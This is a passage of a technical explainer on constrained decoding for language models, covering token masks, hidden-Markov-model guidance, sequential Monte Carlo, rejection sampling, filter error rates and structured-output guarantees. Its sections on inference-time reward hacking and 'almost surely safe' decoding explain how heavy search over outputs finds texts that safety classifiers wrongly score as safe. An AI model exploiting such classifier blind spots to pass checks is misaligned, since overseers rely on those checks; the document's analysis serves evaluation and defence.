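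ASAp can converge very slowly, however. The researchers drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B. ASAp came closer than a mask to the target distribution on two types of programming problem, but not on sentence parsing, for which they had only six examples. Its effect on correct answers varied widely. On one string-processing problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 of the mask's. On another, 69 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 363 of the mask's, because ASAp had barely converged and the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely answer.

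ASAp is slow because it has to encounter each error before it can remove it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text (*Approximately Aligned Decoding*, 2024). *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single sample on a full SQL grammar. The paper's own method trains a small correction model once, in advance, and then takes three to four seconds.

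### Hidden Markov models

Calculating c exactly for a large language model would mean adding up the probabilities of an impractically large number of continuations, because each next-token probability can depend on the entire prefix. GeLaTo (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) and its successor Ctrl-G instead calculate c with a simpler model trained to imitate the large one.

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model, which has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state, then emits a token with a probability that depends only on the next state. Given the current state, the probabilities of future tokens therefore don't depend on earlier states or tokens.

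Ctrl-G pairs this model with a finite automaton for the rule and works backwards from the end of the token budget. Let C(t, z, s) be the probability of finishing in an accepting state, given hidden state z and automaton state s after t tokens. At the end of the budget, C is 1 if s is accepting and 0 if it isn't. Before that,

C(t, z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) × p(w | z′) × C(t + 1, z′, s′)

where the sum covers every next hidden state z′ and every token w, and s′ is the automaton state after reading w. The exact budget mask of Dang and colleagues makes a similar backward pass, but with yes-or-no marks instead of probabilities.

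The decoder multiplies each of the language model's next-token probabilities by the hidden Markov model's estimate of c. The time needed for a whole text grows in proportion to its length, the number of edges in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states. Users can change the rule without retraining either model.

A poor imitation can't make the output invalid, because the estimate is still exactly zero when no valid completion fits the budget. The decoder also never gets stuck. The estimate is an average over next tokens, so if it is positive, at least one next token keeps it positive, and a standard language model gives that token some probability.

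Suppose the imitation gives "snow" a probability of 0.2 after "summer" and 0.4 after "winter", instead of 0.05 and 0.7. The weights are then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so every output still contains "snow", but the decoder writes "summer snow" 43% of the time. That is closer to the correct 9.7% than the mask's 60% is, but still far from it.

Results on CommonGen, the test that requires sentences to use several given words, show how much the exact zeros matter. Two earlier decoders, FUDGE and NADO, also multiply the language model's probabilities by an estimate of future success, but they get the estimate from a neural network, which doesn't guarantee that the output meets the rule. All the results below use GPT-2-large. The NADO figures come from the validation set and the others from the test set.

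| Decoder | Language model trained on the task | Sentences with every required word | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | yes | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| NADO | yes | 88.8% | 30.8 |
| GeLaTo | yes | 100.0% | 34.1 |
| GeLaTo | no | 100.0% | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | no | 100.0% | 31.5 |

How closely the hidden Markov model imitates the language model affects BLEU scores but not whether the output meets the rule. GeLaTo's BLEU score rose as its hidden Markov model predicted GPT-2's output more accurately. GeLaTo's model had 4,096 hidden states, and Ctrl-G's had 32,768.

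Ctrl-G also met every rule in a test on story editing, where a 7-billion-parameter model had to write passages with given phrases, a given length or both. GPT-4, which received the rules in its prompt, met them 57% of the time when continuing a story and 36% when filling a gap. Human raters, who didn't see the rules, scored GPT-4's continuations higher than Ctrl-G's (4.40 against 4.08 out of 5) but its insertions lower (3.44 against 3.67). These figures date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models follow such instructions.

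None of these tests measured how closely the output followed the conditional distribution. GeLaTo used beam search and then picked the most likely result. In the editing test, Ctrl-G drew 128 samples and kept the most likely one. Both procedures are designed to favour probable texts over representative ones.

### Extending the method to nested formats

A hidden Markov model combines easily with a finite automaton because both have a finite number of states. But treating each possible stack of a pushdown automaton as a separate state quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible stacks grows exponentially with their height.

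In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) split the stack into its top symbol and everything below it. An automaton empties the stack by removing the top symbol and then the rest, so the probability of emptying it in n tokens is a sum over all the ways to divide n between the two steps. A program therefore needs to store probabilities only for single symbols, which it can combine for any stack.

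For example, suppose each token is an opening or closing bracket with equal probability. One open bracket closes in exactly one token with probability 1/2, and in exactly three with probability 1/8. Two open brackets close in exactly four tokens if the inner one takes one token and the outer one takes three, or the reverse. Each case has probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, so the total is 1/8.

The full method also tracks the hidden Markov model's state. It covers any rule that a deterministic pushdown automaton can check, and its running time grows polynomially with the length of the text. In tests on balanced brackets, its probabilities matched those computed by listing every possible string of up to ten tokens. Its running time grew quadratically with length, while Ctrl-G's grew exponentially.

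These tests used small, randomly generated hidden Markov models and no text from a large language model. To work with a large language model, the method would first need a way to resolve the mismatch between grammar units and tokens. Scribner and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Baiget and colleagues that turns a grammar into a probability model and trains it on examples. That method doesn't use a language model, and it must be retrained whenever the grammar changes.

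### Sequential Monte Carlo

Another approach lets the mask distort the samples, then corrects the distortion by comparing several texts in progress. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for large language models, using an amount of computation similar to that of beam search. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) combined it with token masks.

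The sampler keeps k unfinished texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Add a token to each particle, drawn from a proposal distribution such as the masked model.
2. Give each particle a weight that corrects for the difference between the proposal and the target.
3. Draw k particles at random from the current ones, in proportion to their weights. Particles with high weights tend to be copied, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

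When the proposal is a masked model, the weight at each step is the total probability of the tokens the mask allowed. On the snow tree, 1,000 particles would split into about 600 that begin with "summer" and 400 that begin with "winter". At the second step, each "summer" particle gets a weight of 0.05 and each "winter" particle gets 0.7. The total weights are 600 × 0.05 = 30 and 400 × 0.7 = 280, so the probability of drawing "summer snow" at the end is 30/310, which is the correct 9.7%.

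With few particles, the correction is only partial. A single particle has no others to be weighed against, so the sampler returns "summer snow" 60% of the time. The share falls to 39% with two particles and 12% with ten. The sampler approaches the conditional distribution as the number of particles grows, at a rate that depends on the proposal.

Dang and colleagues therefore tried to improve the proposal. Their probabilistic version of globally constrained decoding mixes the language model's next-token probabilities with those of a hidden Markov model that takes the rule into account. It also works with nondeterministic automata, which Ctrl-G doesn't support. Because these automata can accept the same text along several paths, the method may count a text more than once, but the weights correct for this.

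The experiment compared three proposals for translating 500 questions into SQL with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right answer.

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Exact budget mask | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| With a hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

Extra particles made more difference than a better proposal. The hidden Markov model added about one point over the budget mask with four particles and almost nothing with eight. On function calls with sixteen particles, it scored about two points higher than the ordinary mask (71.6% against 69.7%).

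The hidden Markov model also made generation 3 to 10 times slower per token, depending on its size, whereas the budget mask added only 10% to the time per token. Preparing the hidden Markov model took two to five hours on one graphics processor. For these tasks, the budget mask with a few more particles seems the better choice.

### Fewer rule checks per token

An ordinary mask checks every token in the vocabulary, which can mean more than 100,000 checks at each step. That is too slow when each check involves running a program. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that checks only the tokens the model proposes. The sampler draws a token and tests it. If the token fails, the sampler removes it from the candidates and draws again.

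The accepted token has the same distribution as it would with a full mask, because removing forbidden tokens doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. After "summer", for example, the sampler draws "sun" 95% of the time, rejects it and then has only "snow" left, so it never needs more than two checks. If it kept rejected tokens among the candidates, it would need 20 draws on average.

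The result still has the mask's distortion, which the method corrects with sequential Monte Carlo. The weight should be the total probability of all allowed tokens. The sampler hasn't checked every token, so it estimates this total from its draws.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues found that this took orders of magnitude fewer checks than a full mask. They showed that the number of checks grows with the KL divergence between the model's distributions with and without the rule. A stronger model, which breaks the rule less often by itself, therefore needs fewer checks.

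### Rejection sampling and its running time

The simplest way to sample from the conditional distribution is to draw whole texts from the unmodified model and return the first one that passes the test. This is exact because the test removes invalid texts without changing the relative frequencies of valid ones.

When the model rarely meets the rule, this method wastes most of its draws. Kim and colleagues asked whether a model could learn the conditional distribution, so that every draw would be usable. Their first theorem shows that this is impossible in general if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. For some language model and rule, both computable in polynomial time, no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the conditional distribution.

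The proof uses a model that writes a logical formula followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that the solution must be correct. Under the conditional distribution, a formula can appear only if it has a solution. A program could therefore test whether any given formula is solvable by feeding it to a model with that distribution, multiplying the next-token probabilities and checking whether the result is above zero. That would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

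The same argument rules out a general polynomial-time method for computing c. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a simple rule such as "contains snow" is hard. Kim and colleagues say they know of no exact method for such rules with neural models, though they don't prove that none exists.

The GUARD method trains a second model to imitate the conditional distribution, draws texts from that model and returns the first one that passes the test. The test is essential because training alone would leave some chance of a violation.

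The second theorem describes the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Let g be the conditional distribution, a′ the trained model and g′ the distribution of the texts that GUARD returns. Then

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − ln(acceptance rate)

where the acceptance rate is the share of draws from a′ that pass the test. The left side measures how poorly the trained model imitates the target. On the right, KL(g‖g′) is the distortion in the final output, and minus the logarithm of the acceptance rate is a measure of wasted draws. Neither can be negative, so better imitation puts a tighter limit on both.

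Suppose training changes the snow tree so that the model starts with "summer" 20% of the time and "winter" 80%, and then writes "snow" with probability 0.5 after "summer" and 0.9 after "winter". The acceptance rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, so the average number of draws per accepted text falls from 3.2 to 1.2. "Summer snow" makes up 0.1/0.82, or 12.2%, of accepted texts, instead of the exact 9.7%. The theorem splits the imitation error of 0.202 into 0.003 for distortion of the output and 0.198 for rejected draws, apart from rounding, so most of the error adds sampling time rather than distortion.

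Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two rules that the original models rarely met:

| Rule | Model | Acceptance rate before training | With GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-token text must contain "amazing" | Gemma-2B | 0.0023 | 0.416 |
| A story with a sad opening must end happily | GPT-2 trained on short stories | 0.005 | 0.306 |

The average number of draws fell from 435 to 2.4 for "amazing" and from 200 to 3.3 for happy endings. Training used up to 800,000 samples for the first rule and 1.5 million for the second. GUARD needs a newly trained model for each rule, whereas one hidden Markov model can be used for many, but GUARD works with any rule that a program can test. In the story experiment, the test was whether a classifier scored the last sentence above 0.98 for joy, so the guarantee of a happy ending depended on the classifier's accuracy.

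Asking for "amazing" in the prompt raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the word tended to appear near the beginning and the texts were more alike. A sampler that wrote "amazing" as the 30th and final token whenever it hadn't appeared earlier also distorted the output. Its divergence from the conditional distribution was 6.06, compared with 0.633 for GUARD.

Some samplers approach the exact distribution by making repeated random changes to a text, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, apply this technique to grammar rules. Kim and colleagues tried a version that drew a whole new text for each change. It converged very slowly, and each change took at least as much computation as a full run of GUARD.

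Rejection sampling returns only valid texts, but its running time has no fixed limit. With an acceptance rate of 0.0023, the chance that 1,000 draws in a row all fail is 10%. At GUARD's rate of 0.416, the chance that 20 draws in a row all fail is about 2 in 100,000. The chance of failure never reaches zero, however many draws are allowed, so a system with a deadline must sometimes return nothing or fall back on another method.

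## Whether complete prevention is possible

Many of the decoders described so far return only valid texts because of masks and tests that people add to a model. Tu and colleagues are describing the models themselves when they write that even much larger ones offer "no guarantee of complete prevention" of undesired behaviour.

The paper names toxicity and hallucination (fluent but false statements) as undesired behaviours, and gives ChatGPT as an example of a larger model. It uses the remark to motivate a new decoding method and doesn't try to prove the remark. It also doesn't consider token masks or a final test that can reject an output.

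### Scoring a prefix with a description of the rule

Their method puts the rule into words and measures how much probability a language model gives to that description when it follows the prefix. For required words, the description is "This will be a sentence with these concepts:" followed by the list. The decoder ranks prefixes by

score = ln p(prefix) + λR

R = ln p(description | prefix) / number of tokens in the description

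where λ is a weight that the user chooses. The paper illustrates this with the same choice between "summer" and "winter" when the text must contain "snow". Suppose R is −2.2 after "summer" and −2.0 after "winter". "Summer" leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, on probability alone, so "winter" ranks first once λ exceeds about 2. Tu and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10.

The method works for any rule that someone can describe in a sentence, and no automaton is that general. But it doesn't enforce the rule, because a prefix that has already broken it only gets a lower score, and the decoder returns the best-scoring text in its beam without checking it against the rule. −λR is also not an admissible heuristic, because it is still positive at a finished valid text, where the remaining cost is zero.

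The table compares the method with ordinary decoding, which was greedy for required words and nucleus sampling for toxicity.

| Measure | Model | Ordinary decoding | With the description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of required words | Falcon-7B | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Coverage of required words | LLaMA-2-13B | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Coverage of required words | Falcon-40B | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Toxicity probability | Falcon-7B | 0.215 | 0.125 |
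| Toxicity probability | Alpaca-7B | 0.140 | 0.108 |

Toxicity probability here is the share of 1,000 prompts for which an automatic scoring service rated at least one of 25 sampled continuations as toxic. The rate for a single continuation is therefore lower, and a value of 0.125 could mean that as few as 0.5% of continuations were toxic. The method reduced toxicity but did not eliminate it.

One reason is that the score is unreliable early in a text. Tu and colleagues tested it on pairs of sentences, one with all the required words and one without, and most models gave the valid sentence the higher score. Accuracy fell sharply when they cut each pair to prefixes that differed only in their last word, which is the kind of choice a decoder has to make. Many models then ranked slightly more than 60% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

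Nonsensical text can also score well. One model, asked to use "scroll", "sunglass", "tattoo", "hair" and "hold", wrote of a woman who "scroll-sunglass-tattooed her arm". All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

### Why training alone leaves violations possible

The strongest argument for the claim comes from the way language models produce probabilities. A model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores with a function called the softmax:

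p(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. An exponential is always positive, so every token has a positive probability. Training can push the score of a forbidden token very low, but no finite score gives a probability of zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can never fully eliminate any text that the original model could produce, and that this limits every method that relies on fine-tuning alone.

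Small probabilities add up over long texts and many users. If each token has a 0.00001 chance of breaking the rule, a 500-token output has a chance of 1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.005. That is about 5,000 violations per million outputs. Reducing the chance to one in a billion per token would still produce about one violation per two million outputs.

The argument shows that violations are possible, but not that they are common. It applies only to sampling from the full distribution. Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling never choose very unlikely tokens, so they would exclude a forbidden token with such a low probability. However, they select tokens by rank without checking the rule. On an unusual prompt, the forbidden token may rank first, and greedy decoding would then choose it every time.

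### Exact zeros and the option to refuse

The argument does not apply to a token blocked by a mask, because the mask sets the token's probability to exactly zero after the softmax, so no amount of sampling can produce it. The 100% keyword results that came with a proof also relied on exact zeros.

A decoder can also return nothing. Rejection sampling, which GUARD uses, leaves the model's probabilities positive but never releases a text that fails the test. The positive-probability argument therefore applies to models and to systems that release whatever a model writes, but not to a system that has a correct test and can return nothing.

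Applications that need a reply every time can use a fixed fallback that is known to pass, such as "Snow." for the snow rule or a polite refusal for a rule against toxicity. *Safety Game* (2025) describes a decoder that chooses among a limited set of candidate replies, one of which is always a safe default. The decoder limits how risky its choice can be relative to that default. However, it relies on an estimate of the risk, so a reply can exceed the limit if the estimate is wrong.

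### Sorting rules by what a program can test

All of this depends on having a correct test, and some rules have none.

| Kind of rule | Example | Test | What a guarantee can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | The text contains "snow" | Text search | The rule itself |
| Grammars | The text is valid JSON | Parser | The rule itself |
| Decidable program properties | The code compiles and passes ten given tests within a second | Compiler and a timed run | The rule itself |
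| Properties that a classifier judges | The text is not toxic | Score from a trained model | The classifier's verdict |
| Properties with no agreed test | The advice is wise | None | Nothing, until someone chooses a substitute |

The wording of a rule can move it from one row to another. "Every quotation must appear word for word in the source document" is a string rule, and a program can enforce it exactly. "The answer must contain no false statements" is much harder to enforce. In their question-answering experiments, Tu and colleagues checked whether answers contained or supported certain correct claims, but they acknowledge that an answer can pass such a check and still include hallucinated information elsewhere.

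Replacing a rule that is hard to enforce with an easier one is often sensible, but the guarantee then covers only the easier rule. For example, a mask can guarantee that a text contains none of 200 listed insults, but the text can still be cruel. Computability theory also limits filtering by meaning, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would do something forbidden.

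*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) makes the same distinction between rules that an automaton can express and properties such as style or safety, which "lack simple logical definitions". Its decoder, TRACE, extends the hidden Markov model approach to these properties. It uses a very simple classifier that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together. TRACE can therefore calculate the average score of all the continuations that the hidden Markov model could produce. An arbitrary neural classifier would require generating and scoring every continuation.

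The simple classifier ignores word order, so it can't recognise an insult made of harmless words. It also steers the model without forbidding anything, unless some token has a weight of exactly zero. Weng and colleagues report lower toxicity than earlier methods with about 10% more decoding time, but they don't claim to prevent toxicity completely.

Even with a perfect classifier of finished texts, an exact prefix check would reject few offensive openings, because almost any of them could still lead to an acceptable text, such as one that goes on to condemn what it has just quoted. The final test would therefore have to catch most unacceptable texts.

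### What a filter with errors can guarantee

A system that releases only texts a classifier accepts can guarantee that the classifier approved every released text. The number of these texts that break the rule depends on the classifier's errors.

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs break the rule, and a filter catches 95% of those while rejecting 1% of the good ones. Out of a million outputs:

| | Outputs | Rejected | Released |
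|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Meet the rule | 980,000 | 9,800 | 970,200 |

Of the 971,200 released outputs, 1,000 (about 0.1%) break the rule. The filter has removed most violations, but a service that releases a million outputs a day would still release about a thousand violations.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general formula for this. The odds that an accepted output is good equal the original odds multiplied by

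chance of accepting a good output / chance of accepting a bad one

Here the original odds are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1, and the multiplier is 0.99/0.05 = 19.8, which gives new odds of about 970 to 1. The multiplier is infinite only if the filter never accepts a bad output. Otherwise, some violations remain unless the model never produces any.

A second filter with the same error rates would reduce the violations to about 50 per million released outputs if its errors were independent of the first filter's. It would achieve nothing if both filters missed the same texts. Real judges often share their errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined eight language models judging answers to mathematics problems. About a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. A majority vote can even make matters worse if it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger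 factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar found this on the mathematics test but not on a test of science questions.

### Trying again after a rejection

When a filter rejects an output, a system can refuse or sample another. Sampling again can raise the share of violations among the released texts.

Suppose the 2% of bad outputs come mostly from a few difficult prompts. On 2% of prompts, 90% of outputs break the rule, and on the rest 0.2% do. If the system draws once per prompt and refuses after a rejection, about 0.1% of released texts break the rule, as before. If the system instead draws until the filter accepts something, each draw on a difficult prompt has a 0.1 × 0.99 = 9.9% chance of being good and accepted, and a 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% chance of being bad and accepted. The text it eventually releases for such a prompt therefore breaks the rule 4.5/14.4, or 31%, of the time. Across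 all prompts, the share of released texts that break the rule rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, because the system now answers the prompts it used to refuse.

More draws cannot solve this. As *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out, with unlimited draws the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the filter's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar derives the exact formula for a limited number of draws. If a is the chance that one draw is both good and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then N draws produce a good released text with probability

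(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor a/s is the precision, and more draws do not change it. On a difficult prompt in the example, going from one draw to ten raises the chance of releasing a good text from 9.9% to 54%, and the chance of releasing a bad one from 4.5% to 25%.

Rao, Yu and colleagues observed this pattern in mathematical reasoning (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026). They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, then asked human experts to check the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two language models that checked the same answers found far fewer errors, rejecting at most 24.4% in the hardest group. A developer who relied on such models to evaluate the filter would have underestimated how many wrong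 answers it accepted.

For a hard rule with an imperfect test, a system should therefore limit the number of retries and refuse after that.

### How a hard search finds the classifier's mistakes

The danger grows when a system looks for the highest score instead of accepting the first text that passes. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs and returns the one that a scoring model, often called a reward model, rates highest. Each score combines the output's true quality with some error, so the highest of many scores is likely to include a large error in the output's favour.

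Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as the search intensifies or reverses exactly once. In the troublesome case, it rises and then falls while the score keeps rising.

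Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the fall with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three reasoning tests. They also tried a correction that trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network does badly on unusual answers, so its error shows how unfamiliar an answer is, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

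| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Corrected score, N = 512 | Familiarity alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BBH-Hard, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost always wrong. Choosing the answer that a small network rated most familiar, without using the reward model, worked much better, even though the network had been trained only on GSM8K. These tests used a small model and measured correctness rather than safety, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. A decoder that searches thousands of texts for the lowest toxicity score can find toxic texts that the classifier misses.

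When a classifier's score is the final check, a pessimistic score is safer because no later step corrects an optimistic error. This is the opposite of the advice for A*, which can use an admissible, or optimistic, heuristic because the search replaces the estimate with the exact cost of a finished text before returning anything.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) provides some theoretical evidence that a better search can avoid the decline. It presents a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking. The paper measures performance by win rate, which is how often the chosen output beats another in a direct comparison. Win rate is useful for general quality, but an output can win most comparisons and still break a hard rule.

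### "Almost surely safe" decoding

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict Tu and colleagues outright. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, they say their approach makes a model's responses safe "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability 1.

Their approach gives each response a safety budget. A separate cost model assigns a nonnegative safety cost to each step of the response, and the decoder subtracts it from the budget. If the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty. The aim is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing tokens, with the lowest average penalty.

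The safety theorem states that if an optimal policy exists and its average penalty is finite, its responses stay within the budget with probability 1. This is because the penalty for going over the budget is infinite, so if even one response in a billion went over, the average penalty would be infinite too.

The theorem is correct but limited in three ways. It defines safety as staying within a budget according to the cost model, so a harmful text that the model assigns a low cost counts as safe. It assumes that a policy with a finite penalty exists, which is close to assuming that complete prevention is possible. And it applies to the optimal policy, which the decoder only approximates.

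That decoder, InferenceGuard, works in blocks of 32 tokens:

1. Sample many possible next blocks, 128 in the main experiments.
2. Give a large but finite penalty to any block that has used up the safety budget, or that a trained network predicts will lead to an unsafe response.
3. If every block gets the penalty, sample again, avoiding the tokens that failed.
4. After the second round, continue with the best blocks available, even if all of them have the penalty.
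5. At the end, return the best-scoring response.

Because of step 4, InferenceGuard can return a response that its own cost model rates as unsafe. In the experiments, it raised the share of responses within the budget from 29.47% to 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, so about one response in eleven still exceeded the budget. For Beaver-7B, which has safety training, the share rose from 75.89% to 100%. The average time per response rose from about one second to 71 seconds for Alpaca and 39 seconds for Beaver.

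Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the predictive network, guide the search and grade the results. The 100% result therefore shows that the search satisfied the cost model on the test prompts, but it doesn't show how many responses a person would call safe. A search that optimises against a cost model is likely to find some unsafe responses that the model wrongly scores as safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model misbehave, to future work.

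The decoder could have removed the remaining failures on Alpaca much more simply, by testing each finished response and replacing any that exceeded the budget with a fixed refusal that the cost model accepts. It would have refused about 9% of the prompts. Guaranteeing that every response passes would then need no theorem about optimal policies, though the guarantee would still apply only to the cost model's scores.

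*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proves a bound for best-of-N sampling with a penalty on cost above a limit d. If at least one of the N candidates is within the limit, a large enough penalty ensures that the chosen one exceeds it by no more than a small margin ε, because the penalty for exceeding it further would outweigh any possible gain in reward. The bound doesn't apply if all N candidates exceed the limit.

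*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) guarantees only that expected safety improves on the original model's. Its method needs a trained classifier to estimate how a text will turn out. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes its token-by-token version as a heuristic "rather than an exact constrained-policy guarantee".

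## Testing a system that claims to guarantee a rule

Suppose a supplier says that a system always returns valid JSON. Before running any tests, a buyer should ask what the developers have proved and under which conditions. Four conditions matter most:

- The proof covers the rule as encoded in the decoder. A decoder that enforces only general JSON syntax can still leave out a required field.
- An ordinary token mask guarantees that each prefix can be completed, but only a budget check guarantees that the completion will fit.
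- Some systems keep the right to return nothing. That may be acceptable, but the buyer needs to know how often it happens.
- The proof concerns an algorithm, and the program that runs it may contain mistakes, like the one in GreatGramma's published design.

If nobody has proved anything, the claim rests on test results alone.

### Reading coverage and failure rates

As with CommonGen, average coverage makes a hard rule look easier to meet than it is. Suppose each text must contain four words and coverage is 97.6%. If misses are independent, the share of texts with all four words is 0.976⁴, or about 91%. If no text ever misses more than one word, the share is 90.4%, and if every failing text misses all four, it is 97.6%. Between 2.4% and 9.6% of texts could therefore fail at the same coverage, so the tester should count the texts that contain all four words.

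A system that passes every test can still break the rule on other outputs. If it fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 tests, this probability falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so if there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. For n tests without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n. Showing by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a million outputs would therefore take about three million tests without a failure.

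This calculation assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. A hundred outputs from nearly identical prompts are much weaker evidence than a hundred from such a sample.

The tester also has to decide whether to count refusals as failures. A system that refuses 91 of 100 requests and handles the other nine correctly has a success rate of 9% if refusals count as failures and 100% if they are excluded.

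### What hosted services promise

OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* says that the model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema". A JSON schema formally describes the fields and types that a JSON text must have. The guide lists two exceptions: the model may refuse for safety reasons, and the output may reach the token limit before it is complete.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar feature as "always valid" and gives the same two exceptions. A refusal arrives with status code 200, the usual web code for success, so a program also has to read the stop reason to tell a refusal from an ordinary answer.

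Anthropic also documents a third exception, which is harder to detect. When a schema limits a field to a list of values, the output may differ from the list in capitalisation. For example, the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" when the list contains "Conversation topic 3". The response has no error or special stop reason, so only a separate check of the output would catch the mismatch.

Both services support only part of the JSON Schema language, and not the same part.

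| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for a number | supported | returns an error |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | supported | returns an error |
| Minimum array length | supported | only 0 or 1 |
| Optional fields | not supported, but a required field may be null | up to 24 |

Large schemas can also exceed a service's limits. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 document extractions with the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The services rejected some schemas, and accuracy sometimes fell even when a service accepted the schema and returned valid JSON. For company filings with a 369-field schema, none of the outputs were valid.

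According to *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), services differ by vendor and version in how strictly they enforce a schema. A test result therefore applies only to the service and version tested, and the buyer should repeat the test after an update.

### JSONSchemaBench

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of enforcement software. It tests six engines on a collection of 9,558 schemas, most from real software projects. Four of the engines are open-source and were run with a small Llama model. The other two are built into OpenAI and Gemini and ran with their providers' own models, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

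Each engine could reject a schema or produce one output for it, which a separate validator then checked. Taking more than 40 seconds to prepare the schema or to generate the output counted as a failure. The table shows results for schemas from the code-hosting site GitHub. The easy ones have 10 to 30 fields and the hard ones 100 to 500. The percentages for valid output are shares of all schemas, including rejected ones.

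| Engine | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 8% | 7% | under 1% | not reported |

Geng and colleagues also report a compliance rate, the share of accepted schemas that led to valid output. On the hard schemas, OpenAI's rate was 100% and Guidance's was 69%, although Guidance produced valid output for more than four times as many schemas. OpenAI's engine rejected the 91% of these schemas that it couldn't enforce reliably, which is the safer choice for a hard rule, but users with those schemas need another method.

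To find out what kinds of mistakes the open-source engines made, the researchers used official test cases for JSON Schema. Each case has a schema and several texts labelled valid or invalid, and the engine has to permit every valid text and block every invalid one. For each kind of failure, the table shows how many of the 45 categories had at least one.

| Failure | Outlines | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
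|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not process the schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Too strict: blocked a valid text | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Too loose: permitted an invalid text | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

An engine that is too strict has an incomplete prefix check, so the model may be unable to write the right answer. An engine that is too loose enforces a weaker rule than the schema states and relies on the model for the rest. XGrammar accepted almost everything, but was too loose in 38 categories. Checking only the outputs can miss an engine that is too loose, because a good model will often write valid text without being forced to.

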